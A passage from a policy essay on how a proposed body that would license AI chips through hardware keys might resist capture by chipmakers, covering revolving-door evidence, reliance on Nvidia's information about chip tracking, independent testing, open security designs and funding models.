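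Suppose a key-holding body had the same bias and decided 10,000 applications a year, with officials who would soon leave handling 7 per cent of them, the share in the patent data. If one in five of those 700 came from the official's future employer, and officials approved these at a rate 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points too high, the body would grant 12 to 17 licences a year that it should have refused. That is a tiny share of the total, but if each licence covered 1,000 chips, they would cover enough to fill a large data centre.

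Chip licensing differs from patent examination in several ways, some of which would make bias less likely. BIS already decides licences with officials from three other departments, so one official's hopes of a job would affect decisions less than a patent examiner's do. A chip licence would also expire within weeks or months, whereas a patent can last 20 years, so a successor could soon correct a bad decision, though the same official might also repeat it at each renewal.

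The applicant would usually be the company that owned the chips, not Nvidia. An official who wanted to work for Nvidia would have to favour its customers and have some reason to think Nvidia would notice. Nvidia might plausibly notice a favour to a large cloud company, but is much less likely to notice one to a small reseller.

Concentration among employers could lead officials to consistently favour one company, instead of spreading favours across many. Patent examiners can choose among dozens of law firms, so any one firm matters little to them. Chip security engineers have few possible employers, of which Nvidia is the most prominent, so officials might all want to please the same company. That would also make the risk easier to monitor.

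*The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) similarly concludes that, for regulators generally, whether the revolving door is desirable can depend on the agency. Evidence from bankers and lawyers is therefore only weak reassurance about licensing officers.

### Loyalty to a former employer

An official may also favour a company he used to work for. This would matter from a new body's first day, before anyone had left it. deHaan and colleagues tested for this on a smaller sample and found no systematic difference between lawyers who had come from private firms and those who had not.

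Newer work on a different group at the SEC did find an effect. *Conflicted Regulators* (Kubic, Silva and Toynbee, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) describes a study of staff who review companies' financial statements after working for accounting firms. Their ties to an old firm could weaken their oversight of its clients, even though they were not judging the firm itself. The effect faded but could last several years, while the SEC restricts such connections only in the first year of employment.

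*When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, a McCombs School of Business account of the same research, attributes the fading to reviewers' professional identity changing as they get used to the norms of their new workplace. This explanation fits Kwak's idea of cultural capture, in which officials sincerely share the industry's outlook. It also suggests that an ordinary conflict rule would be too narrow for chips. A former Nvidia engineer might have to stay out of Nvidia's cases for a year but be free to judge an application from CoreWeave, which buys its chips from Nvidia and has Nvidia as an investor.

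### What cooling-off laws changed

The usual response is a cooling-off period. In *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?*, Law and Long (2012) tested its effects on the state commissions that set American electricity prices by comparing states that adopted restrictions at different times between 1960 and 1996. If commissioners had been favouring utilities in return for jobs, prices should have fallen once the laws made those jobs harder to get.

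Industrial prices were 5 to 9 per cent lower in the first four years after a law passed, and then the difference disappeared. Prices for households and shops did not change measurably. The temporary effect may be overstated, because estimated industrial prices were already 3 to 4 per cent below their earlier level in the five years before a law passed, though that difference was not statistically significant. Law and Long suggest that the effect may have faded because utilities found other ways to influence commissioners, such as lobbying, or because rising costs eventually had to be passed on to customers.

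The laws had a clearer effect on commissioners themselves. Law and Long traced a small sample of 97 commissioners who left between 1994 and 2005. Those barred from later working on cases they had handled served about three years less than others and were about 40 percentage points less likely to go into the private sector. A companion study, *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011), also found that commissioners in states with such laws had less expertise.

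*Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) studies state legislators, who face similar rules. Revolving door laws cut the share of departing legislators who registered as lobbyists within a year by 3.9 percentage points, from 6.1 per cent. They also cut the number of new candidates entering a race by about 15 per cent, and moderates were the most likely to stay away.

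Sitting legislators became more likely to seek re-election, whereas the utility commissioners left sooner. Differences between the rules may explain this. A legislator who must wait a year before lobbying has less reason to leave, but a commissioner who can never work on his old cases after leaving loses job options with each case he takes on, so he has a reason to leave early. A chip licensing officer under a lifetime ban on past matters would have the same reason.

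Some federal officials appear to accept lower pay to avoid restrictions on their later work. These restrictions start to apply once a salary passes a threshold. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, examined payroll data on 22 million federal employees and found salaries bunched just below that threshold, especially in agencies with broad regulatory powers. Wirsching, in *Sorting for K Street*, found the same behaviour among congressional staff after a 2007 law banned higher-paid aides from lobbying their former offices for a year.

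Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* reports estimates by Kalmenovitz and colleagues that removing every restriction would make regulators almost 3 per cent more lenient, while tightening the rules would reduce the supply of labour to the public sector by only 0.14 per cent. The labour supply figure is an average across millions of workers, most of whom have no regulated company waiting to hire them, so it is a poor guide to how a few dozen cryptographers would respond.

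### Who has moved between AI companies and government

The best-documented staff moves in AI are between frontier developers and the government institutes that test their models. Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on making language models follow human intentions, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic, which had agreed to let the institute test its models. The government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

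Britain's AI Security Institute recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, from OpenAI. Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025.

These moves show how much the institutes depend on the companies for talent, but they are poor evidence of bias. When these people joined or left, neither institute could stop a company from releasing a model, so officials had few favors to offer companies. Officials at a key-holding body that hired from the same places would have many more to offer.

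Tarun Chhabra coordinated technology policy at the White House under President Biden while it was tightening chip export controls, and later went to Anthropic to lead its national security policy. Anthropic supports those controls, so the move does not suggest that he weakened them to get the job. But a critic at Nvidia could say that Anthropic had rewarded him for restricting its Chinese rivals. An economist would need evidence like the patent study's to tell whether the job was a reward or the result of shared views.

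Movement between BIS and Nvidia is harder to trace. Patent practitioners must register publicly, which is how Tabakovic and Wollmann found the examiners' new employers, but people who prepare export licence applications don't have to. Some staff probably move through law firms, as they do in patents. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, was a partner at WilmerHale, a firm that advises companies on export rules.

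American conflict rules mostly restrict what former officials do, not where they work. Federal law permanently bars them from representing a company before the government on a specific matter they handled personally, and senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year. A licensing officer could therefore join Nvidia the week after leaving BIS and advise it privately on how to write applications. Japan, by contrast, bars staff of its nuclear regulator from returning to the ministry that promotes nuclear power. Serving American officials must stay out of decisions that affect a company they are negotiating a job with, and generally out of specific matters involving a recent former employer for a year.

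Britain reviews individual appointments. The committee that examined Sunak's new jobs advised him not to lobby the government for the companies, or use privileged information, for two years after he left office. It could not punish anyone who ignored its advice. The government abolished it in October 2025 and gave its work to other bodies.

### How many people could do the work?

Nobody publishes a count of engineers who can design secure chip firmware or run a high-security signing system, so any figure is a guess. Perhaps ten large companies design advanced chips with their own security hardware. If each has 50 to 200 people with the right skills, the total is between 500 and 2,000. Security laboratories, universities and intelligence agencies would add some, though the agencies may be reluctant to lose theirs.

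If the body needs 40 of these specialists and each stays for five years, it must hire eight a year. If 5 per cent of the pool would consider a government salary in any year, and a third of those could pass the security checks and do the job, a pool of 2,000 would supply about 33 candidates for the eight posts, and a pool of 500 would supply about eight.

The body could ban its staff from working for any chipmaker, cloud company or frontier developer for two years after leaving. With the larger pool, the ban would have to deter about three quarters of the candidates before posts went unfilled, although the body would have less choice well before that. With the smaller pool, posts would go unfilled as soon as the ban deterred anyone. It could easily deter most candidates, because specialists' skills would be outdated after two years outside the industry, and some might not be able to afford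 the wait. The body might then have to borrow engineers from the companies, which would create a worse conflict of interest than the one the ban was meant to prevent.

In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) argue that closing the revolving door completely can solve the capture problem, but wastes officials' expertise and forces the public to pay them more. They favour a conditional restriction that still lets skilled officials take good jobs.

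A key-holding body could restrict later jobs only for staff who had judged applications. An engineer who maintained the signing hardware and never saw an applicant's name could leave for Nvidia with little risk of having done it favours, provided he kept the body's secrets. A licensing officer would have ruled on most of the industry within a year or two, so even a rule limited to companies he had judged would bar him from nearly every employer who wanted his skills. But the body would not need to hire licensing officers from the 500 to 2,000 chip security specialists, because much of the work would be checking owners, locations and end uses, which export-control officers, customs investigators and bank compliance staff already know how to do.

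## Can the body know enough without depending on the firms?

A key-holding body staffed entirely by able, honest engineers could still get most of its information from the companies it regulates. Nvidia knows how its chips work, cloud companies know who rents them, and frontier developers know what they compute on them. Information capture is a regulator's dependence on firms for the facts it needs to judge them, and it can bias decisions even when no firm offers the staff a bribe or a job.

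### Too much information, or too little

The law professor Wendy Wagner used the term "information capture" for a slightly different problem in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), arguing that companies can control a regulator by telling it too much. American agencies must answer every significant comment on a proposed rule, and a court may strike the rule down if they overlook one, so a company has good reason to send in everything it has. Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters then examined 90 federal rules on toxic air pollution. Industry submitted about four fifths of the comments, and public interest groups commented on fewer than half of the rules.

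A cloud company could send a licensing officer more documents than the officer has time to read. Suppose it sent 4,000 pages about its data centres a week before its licences ran out. At three minutes a page, one officer would need 200 hours, or five working weeks, to read them. The officer would have to rely on the company's summary or let the chips stop.

In "Complexity, Capacity, and Capture", a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, the political scientist Nolan McCarty studies regulators that know too little. In his model, the harder a subject is for the agency to understand by itself, the closer policy moves to what the firm wants. If the agency has little expertise and the firm's interests are far from the public's, the legislature may do better not to regulate at all.

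Suppose officials want the shortest licence that will not disrupt a long training run. Nvidia knows the right length, but the officials know only that it lies between 0 and 60 days, with every length equally likely. Their best guess is 30 days, which will be wrong by 15 days on average. Even if they cannot tell how much Nvidia is exaggerating, they do better to believe it than to guess, as long as it adds fewer than 15 days. If their own engineers could narrow the range to between 5 and 15 days, a guess would be wrong by only 2.5 days on average, and believing Nvidia would be better only if it added less than that. The engineers could therefore reduce Nvidia's influence a good deal without knowing as much as it does.

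### What the body would have to know

| Subject | Who knows most about it now | Where else the body could look |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | The chipmaker | A laboratory that takes chips apart |
| Firmware | The chipmaker | Its own review of the code, and checks that chips run the reviewed version |
| Ways of tampering | The chipmaker's security team, some academics and the smugglers | Outside attackers whom it pays |
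| Customers' identities | Cloud companies and resellers | Trade and company records, intelligence, inspections |
| What a workload is for | The developer | Very little |

BIS already has this problem with customers. In an interview with Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), listed the bureau's sources as trade and licensing data, intelligence, overseas checks, industry tips and companies' voluntary disclosures. The last two depend on companies choosing to share information.

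The Megaspeed case shows the risk of relying on a chipmaker's own disclosures. Bloomberg reported that the sales to Megaspeed that Nvidia disclosed to the government fell about 50,000 chips short, according to a summary of the coverage in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). Malaysian trade records also show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped all sales to the company. Another supplier may have sold them, but either way the customs records showed imports that Nvidia's assurances had left out.

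Sometimes the company does not know either. Gregory Meeks, of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, described private interviews with Jensen Huang and Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter. He said that Huang had named Teter as the person in charge of export compliance, and that Teter had said it was not really him. Meeks concluded that nobody was in charge. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, compared Nvidia's controls to those of a video game chip company, according to Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026). The New Republic's *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale* reports that Meeks also said Teter knew of no checks by Nvidia on the H200 chips already shipped to China. The transcripts are not public, so these are the lawmakers' accounts.

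A company can also resist rules that would make it collect information about its customers. Semafor reported, again according to Freedom Bunker, that officials drafting the H200 licence terms wanted sellers to know their buyers' cloud customers before shipping and to vet anyone buying more than a few thousand chips. Teter called the first requirement a deal-killer, and Nvidia pushed to raise the vetting threshold to tens of thousands. BIS replied that it routinely works with companies on licence conditions and that four departments approve the final versions. If Nvidia had won, nobody would have collected the information for the government to request.

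The body could check a chip's location more easily than what the chip is doing. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore, which might run ordinary cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Its location would be the same either way. Data centres record each chip's power use, and the pattern can show when a company is training a model, but not what the model is for.

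### Could Nvidia track its chips?

The dispute over location checks is the best example so far of officials needing a technical fact that a chipmaker already had. The most discussed method times a chip's signed reply to a signal from a server at a known place. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a four-millisecond round trip cannot be more than 600 kilometres away. Its owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. The method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to CSET's estimate in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That would distinguish Malaysia from China but not one data centre from its neighbour.

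In 2025, Nvidia told congressional staff that it could not meet the Chip Security Act's location requirement, former staffers told Semafor. The company said tracking would need entirely new technology and would be easy to fool. One former staffer said a committee spent six months correcting what Nvidia had told other offices. Others said the company relied on most aides not having the technical background to argue.

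By December of that year, Reuters had learned that Nvidia had built location software and had been demonstrating it privately for months. The software estimated a chip's position from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). Three months later, the Semiconductor Industry Association still called the Act's tracking requirements untested and potentially infeasible. Nvidia's software suggests that tracking was feasible, as does Representative Foster's account of what the company told him privately, which Nvidia has not confirmed.

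The industry has a partial defence. Nvidia's software was for customers who chose to install it, while a legal requirement has to work against owners who want to cheat. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel also support Nvidia's warning about deception. They note that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract the key that proves its identity, and a machine near the server could then impersonate the chip. They propose instead identifying chips by small physical differences in the hardware, which worked up to 100 per cent of the time in small tests.

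So the association could fairly call the requirements untested at scale, but its solution was harder to defend. The industry wanted regulators to wait until someone had validated the technology "at a global deployment scale". *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, calls this condition a catch-22 because the companies opposing deployment were the ones able to carry it out. It also quotes Nvidia as having called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop".

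CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, gave an independent answer in September 2026, 16 months after the bill's introduction. It examined physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. Only physical inspections and the signal method were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough to qualify. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signals did. CSET concluded that the government could deploy location checks at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", mainly to generate leads for inspectors, and warned that the checks' shortcomings had received too little attention.

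Outsiders still disagree about how much location verification costs. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that setting up a software scheme and maintaining it for several years would cost less than $1 million, which is less than one year's cost of the servers that the same institute thought necessary. Nvidia now runs such a system and could settle the question by publishing its costs.

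CSET would let companies choose their own method at first, so that industry could develop and test solutions before BIS imposed one. That is practical, but BIS would then judge the methods largely on data from companies that preferred the cheapest method. CSET would limit this dependence by having a BIS-certified third party run the servers.

### Boeing's employees as inspectors

When a regulator lacks expertise, it can let a company's own experts make some of the regulator's decisions. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, has long let manufacturers' employees check designs on its behalf while the manufacturers pay them. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees had this role, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

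Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a flight-control program called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had described MCAS to the FAA early in the project, but later increased how far the program could move the horizontal tail in one activation, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that some FAA flight-test staff knew of this change, but that key certification engineers said they did not.

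According to the House Transportation Committee's September 2020 report, a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, and none told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the employees in this role reported undue pressure.

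A committee of experts appointed by the transportation secretary reported in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound and that the FAA should improve it rather than abandon it. The FAA's acting head had told senators that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules for it with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and assign them an adviser at the agency. Companies face fines for interfering with these employees. Manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems, and the FAA must check the assumptions behind new critical features before it delegates decisions about them.

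The results have been mixed. An expert panel created by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of the programme had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against these employees but not eliminated them. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for several violations. In one, a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague who acted for the FAA to approve a 737 MAX in time for delivery, although the colleague had decided that it did not meet the standards. Such pressure evidently continued after the Act, though the FAA detected it in this case. The Act helped less with the fault that blew a panel off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024, which came from missing bolts, not an unsafe design. The FAA's head later told senators that its supervision of Boeing's factories had been "too hands off".

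A key-holding body that delegates might have Nvidia engineers certify the firmware that checks licences. The MCAS change suggests that the body should examine every later version as closely as the first, because a small update could weaken the meter that counts down a licence. The body would also get less warning of mistakes than the FAA gets from public crashes, because a chip with a faulty meter would keep working.

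### BIS's technical advisory committees

At BIS, officials make the decisions but take formal advice from industry through several technical advisory committees, one of which covers computers, semiconductors and telecommunications. Most members are engineers and export specialists from companies, though some are academics, and they sit alongside officials from the departments that share licensing decisions. Members serve for up to four years and need security clearances.

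The committees advise on technical thresholds, licensing procedures and whether foreign companies sell equivalent products. BIS's staff would struggle to get some of this information elsewhere, because it includes companies' unreleased designs and their knowledge of competitors.

The advice matters, for example, in setting thresholds. The first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the rate at which they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which kept the speed but cut the data rate to below the limit. BIS took a year to drop the data-rate limit. A chip engineer could have predicted Nvidia's workaround, but an engineer from Nvidia would have had little reason to say so.

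The law on federal advisory committees requires a fair balance of viewpoints and public meetings, but lets an agency close sessions that deal with classified matters or trade secrets. The semiconductor committee's meetings normally have an open session and a closed one. An outsider can therefore learn who the members are and read the public presentations, but cannot tell whether a company's representative argued for a particular threshold in the closed session. The committee must publish a summary of its closed meetings at least once a year, but the summary need not say which member made which argument.

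A regulator keeps more freedom when it takes advice from companies than when it delegates decisions to them, because officials can reject the advice. But they can only do so sensibly if someone else can tell them when it is wrong. A key-holding body could give seats in its closed sessions to university researchers and security engineers who have clearances and own no shares in the industry. It could also record which company gave each piece of advice, and publish the record once the trade secrets in it were out of date.

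### Independent ways of finding out

A key-holding body with its own test laboratory could buy chips on the open market, so that the chipmaker could not select the samples, and try to defeat their meters. The laboratory would at first know less about each new generation of chips than its designers. But it would only have to check the chipmaker's claims, which takes less knowledge than making the chip.

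Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), work out how many chips such a laboratory should test. FlexHEGs are a proposed design in which a separate security processor on each chip would enforce rules or prove what the chip had done. They suggest that someone other than the manufacturer should test every security processor, and that one finished device in 1,000 should undergo much closer examination. If n devices have been altered and the laboratory samples a share p, the chance of picking at least one altered device is

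1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 0.001, the laboratory has a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one device from a batch of 1,000 altered ones. The chance falls to 18 per cent for a smuggler who needs only 200, while a saboteur who alters 5,000 would almost certainly have at least one picked. The engineers must still recognise the alteration.

Official testing can miss serious flaws. In 2017 researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that security chips made by the German company Infineon had been generating weak cryptographic keys. Accredited laboratories had certified products that contained the faulty code. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards.

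That case supports paying outsiders to attack the chips. Aarne and Petrie would let security researchers obtain randomly selected devices to try new attacks on. Payment matters because a working attack would be valuable to smugglers. If an attack kept 10,000 smuggled chips running and raised the price of each by $10,000, the smuggler could afford to pay tens of millions of dollars for it. The body could not match that price, but it could pay enough for honest researchers to spend months on the work. It should also receive their reports at the same time as the chipmaker, so that the chipmaker can't decide which flaws the body hears about.

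Rival chipmakers already have the expertise. Google tracks its own AI chips, and others in its data centres, for security, two people with direct knowledge told Reuters (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*). If officials had asked Google in 2025, they might have learned that some form of tracking was feasible. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that a decision-maker can rely on interested parties if they compete and it can verify their claims, because each has a reason to reveal what the other hides.

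AMD would readily criticise a standard copied from Nvidia's hardware, but not a lenient rule that also benefited AMD. Chipmakers also speak through one trade association, which makes it harder for officials to hear their disagreements. The body could reduce this problem by questioning companies separately and asking each to find faults in the others' proposals.

### Open designs

Aarne and Petrie doubt that a commercial security module would be good enough for high-stakes use. Chip companies hurry to release products, plan for less determined attackers and sell to customers who cannot judge security well. A non-profit, open-source project could avoid these pressures. Aarne and Petrie point to OpenTitan and Caliptra, which are open designs for the part of a chip that checks its firmware, and to seL4, an open operating-system core. Such projects have limited funds, but governments or philanthropists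 could give them more.

Caliptra's design is public, but it is not independent of the firms, because AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed it together. Publication lets outsiders look for mistakes, but they can miss a subtle, deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie cite Dual_EC_DRBG, a US standard for generating random numbers in which many cryptographers suspect the National Security Agency planted a flaw. They propose that designers justify every choice to reviewers who do not trust them, so that a choice with no good reason would stand out.

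If the reviewers could not agree on a single design, two blocs of countries could each build a security processor for the chip, which would lock if the two outputs differed. Neither bloc could weaken the scheme alone. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the cost of the security measures from, say, 5 per cent of the chip's price to 10 per cent. An industry consortium could similarly pair processors from Nvidia and AMD, although the two companies might share an interest in weak security.

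Openness helps least with physical protection. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that firmware meets its specification, but nobody can prove that a casing will resist every drill and probe. Outsiders also need to check that the chips in a data centre match the published design, which still requires a laboratory equipped to image them.

### The case for secrecy

Chipmakers could reply that this scrutiny would harm both business and security. Nvidia's designs are worth a great deal to Huawei, and a government laboratory would be an obvious target for spies. Publishing a weakness would help smugglers immediately, while fixing it might take years if that required new hardware.

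The body can be given access to trade secrets but barred from publishing them. American officials already commit a crime if they disclose a company's trade secrets without authority, and BIS's advisory committees handle such information in closed sessions. FlexHEGs would reduce the problem further, because the security processor could be open while the rest of the chip remained private.

The security argument is weaker when used to defend keeping designs secret. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, argued in 1883 that a cipher should remain safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Offline licensing follows this principle, since an attacker who reads the public key out of a chip still cannot forge a licence. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reports that Nvidia itself has said product security requires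 "independent validation".

Secrecy is easier to justify for newly discovered flaws and for physical defences. Software researchers commonly give a company about 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it, and the body could allow longer for hardware. But the body would need to set a fixed limit, because a chipmaker that could keep a flaw secret indefinitely would have little reason to repair it.

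Developers would defend the secrecy of their workloads even more firmly, because a description of a training run might reveal how the next model works. The body could avoid much of this conflict if it ignored what a chip computes and based licences on who owns it, where it is and how many others are nearby. It could check these facts without taking the applicant's word. But an approved owner could then rent the chips to a customer the body would have refused.

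## Who would pay for the body, and does it matter?

The key-holding body would need money for a laboratory that takes chips apart and for salaries that can compete with Nvidia's. It might hesitate to refuse a chip company a licence if it raised that money from chip companies, and a government might hesitate to stop chip sales if it earned money from them.

### Five sources of money

| Funding model | Who pays | How a payer could put pressure on the body |
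|---|---|---|
| General taxation | Taxpayers, through a budget that the legislature votes | Lobby the legislature to cut the budget |
| Fee per licence | Chip owners, when they apply | Apply less often, or to another issuer |
| Levy on the industry | Chipmakers, cloud companies or developers, according to size | Lobby over the rate, or blame refusals for a shrinking levy |
| Members' dues | Governments in an international body, or firms in a consortium | Pay late or threaten to leave |
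| Share of sales | Chipmakers, in proportion to exports | Offer the government more sales |

Funding the body through taxes, as Congress funds BIS, would keep the payer furthest from its decisions, but industries could still lobby Congress. By 1980 the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, had angered several industries, partly by proposing limits on television advertising to children. Congress let its funding lapse that year, and the agency briefly closed. A chipmaker that could not influence licensing officers might still persuade Congress to fund too few of them.

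An international body funded by dues would have the same problem. The United States is charged 22 per cent of the United Nations' regular budget and has often paid late. In a consortium that charged members by size, Nvidia would probably owe the most.

A fee per licence also affects security. The developer in the earlier example, with 50,000 chips and a 90-day training run, would need 650,000 weekly licences or 50,000 long ones. At a hypothetical $10 each, the body would collect $6.5 million from weekly licences and $500,000 from long ones. It would therefore have a financial reason to prefer short licences, which are safer, and the developer would have another reason to oppose them. A charge per chip per day would remove both incentives.

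### What one refusal would cost

Suppose the body raises $100 million a year from fees on licensed chips, and one chipmaker provides $80 million of it. The body then discovers a smuggling problem and refuses a quarter of that chipmaker's licences. It loses $20 million, or 20 per cent of its income, for doing its job. If s is the chipmaker's share of the income and r the share of its licences that the body refuses, the loss is

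s × r = 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2.

A levy on average sales over three years makes the body's income fall more gradually. In the first year, two of the three years in the average are normal and one is a quarter lower, so the chipmaker's payment falls by a twelfth, or about $6.7 million, and the body loses 6.7 per cent of its income. If the refusals continue, the loss grows to 13.3 per cent in the second year and 20 per cent in the third. Averaging gives the body time to find other funding, but it doesn't remove the penalty.

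A better method is to fix the budget first and then divide it among the companies, as Britain's Financial Conduct Authority does with the firms it regulates. The body would still collect $100 million after the refusals. The chipmaker's share would fall from 80 to 75 per cent, so it would pay $75 million, and its rivals would pay $25 million instead of $20 million. This protects the body's income, but AMD would pay more whenever the body punished Nvidia, which might make AMD less willing to report on Nvidia.

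The international ethics code for accountants also limits reliance on a single client. An audit firm must take extra precautions if a listed client provides more than 15 per cent of its fees for two years running, and must normally resign after five years. A key-holding body could not follow that rule while one company dominated the chip market.

### Banks that could choose their supervisor

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), created in 1989, oversaw American savings banks and was funded by the fees they paid. A bank could join or leave the OTS by changing its charter, the legal permission under which it operated. In March 2007 Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, moved its bank from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to the OTS.

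Washington Mutual was the largest bank supervised by the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), a Senate report, found that the bank had provided 12 to 15 per cent of the agency's revenue. OTS examiners identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2004 and 2008, but the agency did little to make the bank correct them. The agency's director called the bank "my largest constituent" in an email. Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008, the largest bank failure in American history, and in 2010 Congress voted to abolish the OTS.

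The case fits the theory, but dependence on fees may not have caused the agency's leniency. Its leaders also believed in light regulation, so they might have been just as lenient on a tax-funded budget. The Federal Reserve did not depend on examination fees, and it also failed to restrain banks that later needed rescuing.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Sumit Agarwal and colleagues, 2014) makes a cleaner comparison, because federal and state supervisors take turns examining many of the same state-chartered banks on a preset schedule. Federal supervisors were almost twice as likely to lower a bank's rating. States with more lenient supervisors also had more bank failures. State supervisors typically charge the banks they examine and can lose them if they switch to a national charter, while the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation did not charge these banks for examinations.

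A critic of fees would expect that pattern, but Agarwal and colleagues traced the gap mainly to the weight that state supervisors gave to local economic conditions, and partly to differences in resources. They found no support for explanations based on self-interest, including hopes of later jobs in banking. Their comparison cannot isolate the effect of fees, because the two kinds of supervisor differ in many other ways.

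Whether companies can choose their supervisor may therefore matter more than the fee. A chip's firmware could hold the public keys of several issuers, such as one American, one British and one Japanese. If any of them could license any chip, a cloud company could apply to the most lenient, and an issuer that depended on fees would have a reason to be lenient. The scheme could prevent this by assigning each chip to one issuer based on the chip's location. Petrie's idea of requiring signatures from several regulators would go further, because the strictest regulator whose signature was needed would decide.

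### Drug fees and deadlines

American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1992, when Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act to speed up drug reviews. In return, the agency promised to complete most reviews by fixed deadlines. The median time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to GAO. Fees now cover roughly two thirds of what the FDA spends on regulating human medicines.

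Drug companies owe the FDA a fee when they apply for approval, and they aren't entitled to a refund if they are rejected, so they are not paying for approval itself. The fees give the industry influence over the review timetable, because the FDA negotiates its performance goals with drug companies before Congress renews the fees every five years. Patients' groups have a right to be consulted, but they don't provide the money.

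The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who co-edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, studied how the timetable affected the decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), which he wrote with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The odds that a company would later withdraw a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times higher if it was approved just before the deadline. The number of withdrawals was small, and the plausible range ran from 1.3 to almost 28. FDA staff disputed the data. In a larger analysis in 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that these drugs had more safety problems afterwards.

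Rushed discussion at the end of a review is a more likely explanation for the pattern than the difficulty of the drugs. Difficult drugs probably take longer to review, which could explain some of it, but the comparison group also included drugs approved after the deadline, and many of those were presumably difficult too.

A chip company that paid fees would probably also ask for deadlines on the body's decisions. Renewals would have a deadline anyway, because the old licence would expire on a known date. The consequence of missing a deadline matters more than the deadline itself. If the application were approved automatically, a company could gain by submitting a complicated one late. If the chips stopped working instead, honest customers would suffer from the body's delays and complain to Congress.

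### Washington's share of chip sales

The United States has already tried taking a share of sales. In August 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H20 chip to China if it gave the government 15 per cent of the revenue, and AMD received similar terms. *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026) quotes him explaining that he wanted Nvidia's chief executive to "pay us as a country something". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the deal as a model for other companies, according to Fortune (2025).

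The government announced the price before it had worked out how to collect it. According to Tom's Hardware, a White House spokeswoman said the Commerce Department was still settling the legality and mechanics. Later that month Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the government had expressed an "expectation" of 15 per cent but had published no regulation requiring it. A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the licences did not spell out the payment as a condition. An outsider could not have checked whether Nvidia was complying, because neither the licences nor any published regulation set out the payment.

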